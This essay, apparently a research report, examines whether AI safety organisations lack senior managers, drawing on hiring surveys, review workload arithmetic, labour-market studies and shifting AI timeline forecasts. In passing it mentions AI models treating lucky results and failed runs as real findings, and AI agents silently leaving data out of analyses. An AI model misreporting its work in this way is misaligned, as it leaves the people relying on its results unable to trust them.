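METR can't hire enough people, even though it advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI companies, up to $503,000 according to the Chinese summary. It is the best-documented case of an employer that has tried paying more, which an economist might require before calling a post hard to fill.

But METR can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing AI company may be worth more than the salary. Its president, Chris Painter, thought more company employees might join if clear regulation gave the work firmer support, and the field could then grow very quickly. METR is also unusual among nonprofits, and its top salary is probably for technical work. For many experienced managers, joining a safety organisation still means a large pay cut. Some advisers at 80,000 Hours call such a move an "impact sabbatical", a few years at a lower salary before returning to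 the private sector.

Paying leaders more would add little to an organisation's total budget. If an organisation has 40 staff who cost $200,000 each, it spends $8 million on staff, and paying its chief operating officer $150,000 more would raise that by less than 2%. Resistance to unequal pay may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. One commenter on Nick's post, who had worked at several charities, argued that directors should not earn much more than the rest of the team. Nick also questioned high senior salaries and wondered whether the money would be better spent on more researchers.

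Pay could therefore explain much of the shortage of managers, though it doesn't fully explain METR's shortage of researchers. No organisation has published the results of doubling the salary for a leadership post it had failed to fill.

### Who reports the shortage

Nearly everyone who reports the shortage has some stake in it. 80,000 Hours advises people who might take these jobs, Kidd runs a programme that employs research managers, and the organisers of the Generator Residency needed applicants. The two professionals who interviewed safety organisations were looking for work in the field, and warned that this made them more likely to see a gap. When asked which posts are hardest to fill, managers will also name some even if hiring is no harder than in other industries, and none of the surveys includes a comparison group.

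MATS mainly trains researchers, though, so Kidd gains little from saying that the field needs managers more. Organisations have also acted as if the shortage were real. Many train and promote junior staff into senior posts because they can't find suitable outsiders, according to 80,000 Hours, and some researchers have become managers out of duty.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that some organisations have trouble hiring senior operations staff and research managers on their current terms. It is weaker for executive directors, and there is almost none for founders. It also doesn't show how much of the difficulty would remain if employers paid more and searched more widely.

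### How long it takes to find or train a leader

No one has measured lead time for leaders in AI safety. The closest evidence is individual cases and opinions, and the lead times in them vary widely depending on where the leader comes from.

For an experienced manager from another industry, the first obstacle can be a slow hiring process. One senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. That may be an extreme case, but other interviewees also described posts that stayed open for months. Part of this delay is the employer's choice. A technology professional recalled that the most effective companies made an offer to the first candidate who met all the requirements, instead of waiting to compare everyone.

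The new manager then has to learn the field, and people disagree sharply about how long this takes. Several staff at the organisations thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most operations and management roles in weeks. One such person, who was hired to deal with outside institutions and had no experience of AI safety, learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. A fieldbuilder who read these claims doubted anyone could do it so fast without a lot of individual mentoring. The disagreement may be about which decisions the person will make. Someone can learn the names of the main organisations and research areas in a month, but may need much longer to judge which of them deserve funding.

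As a rough guess, the search takes three to eight months, the person's notice period one to three, and learning the field one to six, for a total lead time of 5 to 17 months. Only the eight-month search and the one-month learning period are based on reported cases.

Training a junior person takes longer. The first Generator Residency lasted about three months in summer 2026 and aimed to place most residents who wanted jobs within a year of finishing. Someone who found a job at the end of that year would have spent about 15 months getting a first job. 80,000 Hours reports that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty to start making a difference in AI policy. The interviewed staff thought that the judgment and outside relationships needed for senior posts take years, sometimes decades, to develop. If three years in the job were enough to manage a team, training a manager would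 take a little over four years in total.

Promotion from within may be the quickest route, since a junior operations manager already knows the organisation and can take over a superior's job one part at a time. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate whose strategic judgment they trusted to stand in for the organisation's leaders. But promotion leaves the junior post empty, and a group of five has few people to promote. Nobody has published how long promoted staff took to become effective, or how many never did.

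Zurek reports that the philanthropic adviser Longview grew from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in the same period. An organisation can therefore fill several demanding posts within a year, though many grantmakers start young and new hires may not be effective yet.

Funders could easily collect much better data by asking each organisation they support when it decided to create a leadership post, when someone started, and when that person could do the job without close supervision. They would need to include searches that ended without a hire, because averaging only the successful ones would make lead times look too short.

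## Whether cheap AI labour makes human leaders scarcer

People who hire for AI safety organisations generally expect AI to make experienced staff more valuable. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and skill in coordinating AI systems. This agrees with the premise that cheap AI labour raises the need for people to direct work, but it is only a forecast. Evidence from code review, hiring and software teams suggests that AI raises the need for some kinds of leader and may lower it for others.

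### What employers expect

The interviewees said that supervisors were already scarce. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality falls, so even organisations with money for more staff tend to hire only people who need little supervision. They thought AI was making the shortage worse, because senior engineers use it much better than juniors do. Juniors often accept badly designed AI-written code that a senior would notice and correct, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

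AI could also relieve the shortage. A senior researcher who spends ten hours a week mentoring two juniors could give the juniors' work to AI agents instead, and would save time if supervising the agents took less than ten hours a week. But a few years later, the field would have fewer juniors to promote.

MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use the results to choose the next one. Connectors link theory to experiments and start new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are better at managing people and projects, or at explaining the work to others. Connectors and Amplifiers both mainly direct research, Connectors by deciding what is worth doing and Amplifiers by organising the people who do it.

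These types come from 31 interviews that MATS held in early 2024, reported by yams, Jones and colleagues. Safety teams at AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff mainly wanted Iterators, while organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted Amplifiers. Few wanted Connectors, because a Connector had usually founded the organisation and already supplied the ideas. In late 2025 technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI did more of the daily experimental work.

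A reader asked how accurate the 2024 report had proved, and MATS replied that it had not formally checked. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs, so there is little to check. They did expect growing organisations to need more Amplifiers, and that seems right so far. About 18 months after the report, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" of fieldbuilding, and organisations still report trouble filling management posts. But growth alone would explain this, even if AI had no effect.

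It is too early to judge the newer forecasts that connectors will become more valuable by late 2027 and that junior execution roles will decline between then and late 2030. They come largely from founders and team leads, who may be inclined to think that their own kind of skill will lose its value last.

### Hours of review

Suppose a safety organisation finishes ten projects a quarter, and a senior researcher spends 20 hours reviewing each one. The reviews take 200 hours, less than half of one person's working time. With AI labour, the organisation might finish fifty projects. Even if better logs and summaries cut each review to 12 hours, the total would rise to 600 hours, too much for one person. Each review would have to take 4 hours to keep the total at 200.

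More generally, if the number of projects rises by a factor of v, the need for senior reviewers rises unless the time per review falls by at least the same factor. So the premise depends on whether AI speeds up judging research as much as it speeds up producing it.

The organisation could save time by giving only ten of its fifty projects the full 20-hour review and publishing the other forty unread. If one project in ten contained a serious error, and a full review always found it, about four errors would get through each quarter. That might be tolerable for minor experiments but not for the tests a company relies on to decide whether to release a model.

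AI could also do some of the reviewing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. A panel of three AI reviewers criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms. About 82% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct.

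Human reviewers rarely agree with one another either, so this doesn't make the AI reviewers worse than people. Two human reviewers overlapped on 3.4% of their points, compared with 5.1% for a person and an AI, and 20.9% for two AIs. Adding more AI reviewers therefore brings in fewer new criticisms than adding people. Someone also still has to find the wrong points, which make up roughly one in five of the new ones.

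A trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had similar results. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54% of the authors and reviewers who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful, and 49% said the AI had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Both studies suggest that AI review currently improves experts' judgment more than it saves their time. A cut from 20 hours to 12 therefore seems more plausible than a cut to 4, but nobody has measured either in safety research.

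### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to merge twice as many code changes per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from about 21 code changes a month to 44. The main estimate of AI's own effect is a smaller increase of 46%, because the doubling also includes factors that affected everyone at the company.

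With new staff, the company's total code changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by moving reviews to AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%, and much of the remaining human review was approval without comment.

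These figures imply that people commented on about 3.1 × 21/39 = 1.7 times as many changes as before. If a careful review took as long as it used to, the company needed about 70% more human review to produce three times as much code, so the need for human judgment rose far more slowly than output.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This could mean that the company used to review more than necessary, in which case an organisation with cheap AI labour needs far fewer senior reviewers than one would expect from its output. Or reversals could be a poor measure of quality. As He and colleagues point out, counting reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

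The optimistic reading is more plausible for software, where bad code often breaks something soon after release, than for safety research, where mistakes can stay hidden until a model does harm. A safety organisation that copied this company's review process could therefore make more mistakes without seeing any change in its figures.

The study also casts some doubt on the claim that senior engineers gain much more from AI. Adopting AI was associated with 27% more code changes for ordinary engineers, 42% more for senior engineers and 39% more for staff engineers, the next rank up. The differences between ranks were not statistically significant. Senior engineers may still have written better code, which a count of changes wouldn't measure.

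Managers gained the most, at 86%, though the sample included only 42 of them. He and colleagues suggest that managers who had written little code could now contribute more. An organisation short of leaders might not welcome this if its managers wrote code in the hours they used to spend directing others.

### Junior and senior hiring

If cheap AI labour made experienced people scarcer, companies that use it should compete harder for them. Studies of the wider economy show a clear change in employment among young workers but much less change among more senior workers.

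*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the others. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because more young employees left or were laid off.

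*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used CVs and job adverts from more than 280,000 American firms. It classed firms as adopters if they had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. Junior employment at adopters fell about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015, and the trend didn't change after 2022.

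This unbroken trend fits poorly with the premise. Firms that adopted AI seem to have replaced or stopped hiring some of the people who carry out work, without needing more people to direct it than they would have needed anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little effect on base pay, though their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior person's pay. Their best evidence for the premise is that experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice rather than from textbooks.

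More recent figures show a similar pattern but are hard to interpret. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment rose 6.7% over five years at companies adopting AI, while junior employment fell 3%. But 6.7% over five years is only 1.3% a year, and Hosseini and Lichtinger's results suggest that such companies would have added senior staff anyway.

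The contrast is much sharper in cybersecurity, a field close to AI safety. Roles with senior titles grew 65% and junior roles 5.9% across the G7 economies, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). AI has given attackers new tools, so some of the senior growth may come from extra security work rather than from AI taking over juniors' tasks. The figures come from an industry consortium that promotes retraining.

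Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the fall in junior employment began too early for AI to have caused it. Job adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Adverts for junior and senior posts then fell roughly in parallel.

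They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If nobody hires or leaves for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Something similar could happen to junior jobs if firms stopped hiring but kept promoting people.

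Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Later data strengthen their case, since the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The gap remains when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

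Hosseini and Lichtinger answer the objection about timing differently. Firms may have cut junior hiring early because they expected AI to do the work soon. If they expected too much, junior hiring could recover. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* describes employers in exposed occupations as favouring experienced staff rather than cutting junior posts, and lists interest rates and business uncertainty among other possible causes.

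The studies moderately support the view that AI reduces demand for junior staff, but give little support to the view that it increases total demand for senior staff. Most of the data covers ordinary companies, and much of it predates AI agents that can finish a day's work alone. Demand for senior staff might grow only once such agents are common.

### Directing AI and leading people

Even if organisations need many more people to direct AI, they may not need experienced managers. *Building AI Research Fleets*, a forum essay, predicts that automation will make every researcher a middle manager in charge of many specialised AI agents. If that is right, the field already has over a thousand people who could learn to direct AI, and thousands more finishing fellowships.

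Whether they would be good at it depends partly on how similar directing AI is to leading people. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested 249 people on both. Each led six groups of three people and six groups of three AI agents through puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Each group member had clues that the others lacked. The leader had to draw these out in conversation, then estimate how likely each of five answers was.

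People who led human groups well usually led AI groups well too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for the imprecision of each test. Being quick at puzzles and typing explained some of this, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after accounting for those abilities. Good leaders of both people and AI asked more questions and had more back-and-forth in their conversations. A positive tone went with better results in human groups but made no clear difference with AI.

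A good leader, one standard deviation above average, solved 53% of the puzzles, while a bad one, one standard deviation below, solved 10%. So who directed the AI would matter a great deal, at least in tasks like these.

But the AI agents in the experiment stood in for human teammates. They held clues and answered questions, and the leader never had to check whether an agent had left half the data out of an analysis without saying so. Leaders also didn't have to choose the problem, keep someone motivated for a year or dismiss anyone. The experiment therefore suggests that gathering information and reaching a decision take similar skills with people and with AI, but it can't show whether a good executive would notice a flaw in an AI-run experiment, or whether a researcher who does notice such flaws could run a department.

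Testing leadership with AI agents could help with the shortage of leaders, because it costs much less than testing with people. Scores did not depend on age, gender, ethnicity or education, so employers might use such a test to find capable leaders who have never held a management post. Researchers would first have to show that the scores predict success in real jobs, which Weidmann and colleagues describe as the next step.

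### Smaller teams

AI labour can also remove the need for a manager by shrinking the team. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a software project of about 535,000 lines, to another programming language in 11 days. Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the directing, with a team's support, and estimated that the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

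Rewriting a program is an unusually good task for AI because the old version shows exactly what the new one should do. Few safety projects start with such a clear standard, but AI could do similarly well on the parts of safety work that do, such as rebuilding a set of tests for a new model.

If AI lets safety organisations stay small, they will need fewer Amplifiers. In the 2024 interviews, groups with fewer than ten staff could usually rely on their founders for management, and the need for Amplifiers became strong at around 20 staff. A group of eight that used AI to do the work of 25 might never reach that size.

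The number of managers depends on the number of staff, while the hours spent directing work depend on the number of projects, so one can fall while the other rises. Suppose an organisation has 40 people, with six reporting to each manager, and AI makes each person 2.17 times as productive, as in the earlier example of a researcher whose execution work becomes ten times as fast.

| How strongly demand responds to lower cost (η) | Staff | Managers of people | Projects, and hours of directing |
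|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 4.4 | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 | 59 | 9.6 | 3.2 times |

In the middle row, the organisation directs 50% more work with two fewer managers, because the remaining researchers spend most of their time directing AI. AI might also let each manager handle more people by taking over scheduling and progress reports. If managers could handle twelve people instead of six, even the organisation of 59 would need only about five managers.

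AI may eventually learn to do the rest of a manager's job. Its poor results at running a café and a shop suggest it can't yet, but a newly trained leader might have only a short time before it can.

### Computing power

Some organisations may run out of money for AI before they run out of people to direct it. Wen and colleagues' automated project cost about $18,000. At that price, fifty projects would cost $900,000 a quarter. The 600 hours of review in the earlier example would cost $90,000 at $150 an hour. A nonprofit with a budget of $1 million a year could pay for far too few projects to keep its reviewers busy.

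The cost varies a lot with the kind of work. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on its main AI coding tool reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026, or about $10,000 a year, a small fraction of an engineer's salary. Research that trains or repeatedly tests large models costs far more. Big donors could pay for much of it, but they can't buy access to models that companies keep for their own staff.

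When computing power is scarce, an organisation needs less time for review but better judgment about what to run. If it can run only five of fifty good proposals, one person with excellent research taste may be more useful than several competent managers. This shifts the need towards Connectors, and a small organisation may need only one.

### Bargaining power

Leaders may also become less powerful as AI labour gets cheaper. Before Anthropic went public, a writer on an AI safety forum argued that safety staff would soon lose much of their influence over AI companies, which listen to them partly because they are hard to replace. If AI could do 40% of a junior safety researcher's job and the share kept rising, a threat to resign would soon stop worrying anyone. The writer thought safety researchers might stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months, and wanted them to use that time to get safety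 requirements into certification, contracts and liability rules, which would outlast their leverage.

Readers disagreed about whether safety staff had any leverage to lose. One suggested that companies may fund safety research mainly to please their best capabilities researchers. If so, automating safety research would change little, and the turning point would come only when AI replaced those capabilities researchers. Another strongly disagreed that safety researchers have no leverage now.

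The forecast of 12 to 18 months has little evidence behind it, but the mechanism is plausible. A head of safety can demand more from a company if fifty researchers might leave too than if the department consists of AI agents, which would stay. With AI agents, the company might need its head of safety more than ever to judge their work, yet find that person easier to overrule. An auditor or regulator whose authority comes from law would not lose influence this way.

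### Which leaders the argument supports

The word "leader" covers people whose jobs AI labour affects in quite different ways. Some lead other people, some direct the work of AI, and some hold authority or trust that others are unwilling to give to a machine. The founder of a small nonprofit usually does all three.

Cheap AI labour is a weak reason to expect a greater shortage of leaders who manage people. Organisations need more of these leaders when they hire more staff, and the money that philanthropists hope to spend is a better reason than AI to expect more hiring. If AI keeps teams small, organisations will need fewer heads of operations and people managers than their budgets would once have required. A funder who expects rapid automation should therefore be cautious about training large numbers of general managers.

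The argument is much stronger for directors of AI work. The amount of work to direct rises even when staff numbers fall, and AI reviewers don't yet save enough expert time to offset this. But these directors mainly need research taste and the ability to find mistakes, which MATS's interviewees considered essential and hard to develop. Many of these directors could be today's researchers in changed roles. Training them would mean giving researchers practice at choosing questions and checking AI's results, rather than recruiting executives from other industries. Their jobs are also the most exposed if AI learns to judge research, so they could be needed only for a short time.

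It is harder to judge whether cheap AI labour makes people with authority and others' trust scarcer, because it affects the need for them only indirectly. A law that requires an audit creates work for someone who can sign the audit, however cheap the testing becomes. MATS's interviewees thought that good policy staff needed experience inside government and working relationships with people who disagree with them. AI could cheaply write a hundred briefings for an official, but the official would still have time to read only a few and would probably choose those from people they knew.

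Automation could also make such people more important inside AI companies. Dozens or hundreds of employees may see parts of a major model before its release, and any of them can object if the company's leaders plan to misuse it. If AI does most of their work, the few who remain will be responsible for noticing such plans and refusing to help. This is a reason to want trustworthy people in those posts even after the end date, when AI directs research as well as they do, though companies may not choose to keep them.

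## What "slower than expected" means and how it changes demand

The fifth premise is that the shift date may come later than prominent forecasters expect. In late 2025 many people in the industry would have agreed. By November 2026 the best-known forecasters had moved their dates earlier, so the premise has less support than it did the year before. Slower progress would change how long leaders are needed as well as when, because some kinds of delay would lengthen the need and others would shorten it.

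### The AI 2027 scenario

People who say that AI is behind schedule usually mean the schedule in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In its *Takeoff Forecast*, a fictional company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. AI then automates most of the remaining research, and superintelligence follows within the year.

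Several of the people who wrote the scenario expected AI to progress more slowly than it describes. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But Kokotajlo wrote in a post, quoted in Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that their forecasts were already later than 2027 by the time they published. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast behind the scenario, had predicted that this step would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought. AI could therefore fall well behind the scenario and still progress faster than some of the people who wrote it had expected.

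In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, coding becomes fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027, and the year from there to superintelligence would take about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

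The 65% is an average of very different measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted, while the best score on a coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. A critic quoted in a discussion on Second Thoughts objected that AI's speed-up of research, probably the most important measure, was at only 17% of its predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained part of this gap by saying they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, so AI had started further back than they first thought.

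They raised the grade to about 75% in July 2026. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%, depending on what is included.

### Revisions in both directions

In October 2025 opinion in the industry was gloomy. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents were "slop" and would take another decade to work. Wiblin recalls that two months later, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Progress had not slowed over those two months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times as fast since September 2024 as in the two years before. GPT-5 was also on trend, but people had hoped for more.

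Newspapers were still reporting pessimism about AI progress after programmers' opinion of AI agents had reversed. The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates at the end of December 2025, and in January the Irish Examiner reported that the group now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

The table shows how the two main forecasters have since changed their median forecasts. The first two rows are for an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to code. The last two rows are for a more demanding milestone, an AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers in the world.

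| Forecast | AI replaces | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Software engineers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Software engineers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Researchers | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

Some of these changes came from new data and some from new opinions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. If ten doublings remained, this alone would make the forecast date 15 months earlier. After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's engineers from three years to one, at 80% reliability. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months, without any change in the trend.

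### The time-horizon trend

The length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months until mid-2024, and has doubled about every four months since. Over a year, task length grows to 3.3 times its starting value at the old rate and 8 times at the new one. An organisation that needed AI to handle tasks 32 times as long as today's would wait nearly three years at the old rate and 20 months at the new one.

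METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, so the trend is not evidence that progress on well-defined work is slowing.

It is much less clear which time horizon would mark the shift date. The AI Futures Project has the same difficulty with its own milestones, and doubts that any finite time horizon corresponds to replacing a company's engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore adds two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The second method assumes that u − 1, where u is the speed-up, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. On those estimates, u − 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which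 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until about May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the starting figures. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold speed-up in April, and their reports implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Those figures give a date of around January 2027. Kokotajlo thought the staff were probably overestimating, but the example shows that people who agree on the method can still disagree by more than a year.

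### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it might miss these goals.

OpenAI probably met the first goal if an intern is someone who does useful work under close supervision, but probably not if an intern should be able to spend a summer on an open question and come back with a reliable answer. By autumn its models could write the code for an experiment, run it and analyse the results, but in Epoch AI's tests they also treated lucky results and failed runs as real findings.

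An organisation could reach its shift date with interns of the first kind, because they do execution work and need a lot of direction. The March 2028 goal is closer to an end date for research.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The main reason for the latest revision is METR's conclusion that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

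Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave this less than a 4% chance by November. They now think AI able to replace a company's researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. For these dates, they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

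Their different methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports. Lorica notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Short-term measurements have already misled people once this year. In spring, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index showed six months of progress in three, but over the next two months progress seemed to return to its old rate. In July, Wiblin reasonably concluded that the company had trained an unusually large model. Mowshowitz explains that the acceleration shows up only when newer, unreleased models are included, so someone with only public data could still believe the pace had hardly changed.

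Other evidence supports later dates. In September, METR (2026) found Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than Fable 5.1 at tasks a computer can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Its previous estimate was about 15%, so this more cautious forecast has also moved toward earlier dates.

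The record therefore doesn't justify adding a year or two to every prominent forecast. Someone who did that in January would have ended up further from the forecasters' current view. The shift date could still be late, but mostly for reasons that these forecasts give little weight or leave out, such as messy work, slow adoption and deliberate pacing.

### Whether computing power will hold AI back

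AI researchers need time to think of ideas and chips to test them. If a company replaced all its researchers with AI but didn't add chips, progress might speed up enormously or only a little.

Wiblin gives the case that AI labour might speed up research only a little. Anthropic has grown from tens of staff to thousands without radically speeding up its research. A researcher told him that some tasks that took a year during a doctorate a decade ago now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code, yet progress stayed roughly constant over that decade. Problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, so much more labour may be needed just to keep the same pace.

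Cotra uses a simple model to draw a different lesson from METR's findings. Let L be research labour, C the computing power available for experiments, and R the rate at which researchers find ways to get more from each chip. If labour and computing power matter equally,

R = L^½ × C^½

With C fixed, doubling R requires four times as much labour. Progress comes from both better methods and growth in chips, so R has to rise by more than the overall pace of progress. Cotra estimates that R must have risen two- to threefold, which requires four to nine times as much labour, or perhaps ten times as easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

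If computing power mattered three times as much as labour, the exponents would be ¼ and ¾, and a twelvefold speed-up of labour would raise R by a factor of only 1.9. The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of chips. A stricter version is

R = 1 / (½/L + ½/C)

If L and C both start at 1, R can then never exceed 2 without more chips, even with unlimited labour. METR's results suggest that Anthropic is already at or beyond this limit, so chips probably restrict research less severely than the limit implies. But this conclusion depends on the estimate of the acceleration. If the acceleration were 1.4, a limit of 2 would still be possible.

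METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it. A shortage could also come later. Wiblin expects AI companies to be buying a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which they could no longer grow by taking supplies from phones and games.

The shortage already affects prices. Renting an H100, an AI chip released in 2022, cost 50% more in July 2026 than in December 2025. This matters little for coding, because Redwood Research found that AI completes METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. Even if customers paid the whole increase, that figure would rise to only about 4.5%. For a nonprofit whose experiments need many chips, higher prices could delay the shift date.

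### Four kinds of slowness

Suppose an organisation expects its shift date in one year and its end date in four. It then needs additional leaders for three years.

**Slower growth in ability** delays both dates in proportion. If progress goes at a fraction p of the expected pace, a date t years away moves to t/p, and the period of need lasts

(E − S) / p

At two-thirds of the expected pace, the shift date is 1.5 years away and the end date is 6 years away. The need starts six months later but lasts 4.5 years instead of 3. A shortage of chips could have this effect if it began soon.

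**Messy work lagging behind clean work** delays only the end date. Coding agents arrive on time, so the need still begins in one year. If AI learns to direct work at two-thirds of the expected pace, the need lasts five years, until year six. This kind of slowness has the most evidence behind it, since Hong found that even the newest models fell short of an employee's standard on real work at Epoch. Some forecasters already expect something like it. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave an earlier date than Lifland for the automation of coding but a later one for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

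**Slow adoption** affects each organisation differently. If this one takes an extra year to change how it works, its shift date is two years away, but its end date might still be four years away, leaving only two years of need. An organisation that is slow to give AI its coding would probably also be slow to give it management, so both dates would slip.

AI companies won't wait for a safety organisation that is slow to automate its work. They have stronger models than they release, and far more computing power to run them. The slow organisation would therefore have more models to test while its staff still did much of the work by hand. Its managers might report no particular shortage of leaders even as the number needed to address the problem rose. It would also need senior operations staff to reorganise the work.

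Customers in general do not seem slow to buy AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026. But reorganising around AI is harder than buying it.

**Deliberate pacing** means that companies or governments choose to slow AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each such model would otherwise take six months, the wait would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and slow the pace by a quarter to a third. If AI had already cut the cycle to three months, a 90-day wait would halve the pace. These figures are upper limits on the slowdown, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

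Lifland and colleagues want to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei opposes a general pause. Wiblin, who declined to sign a well-known call for a pause in 2023, now thinks the benefits of slowing down are close to outweighing the downsides.

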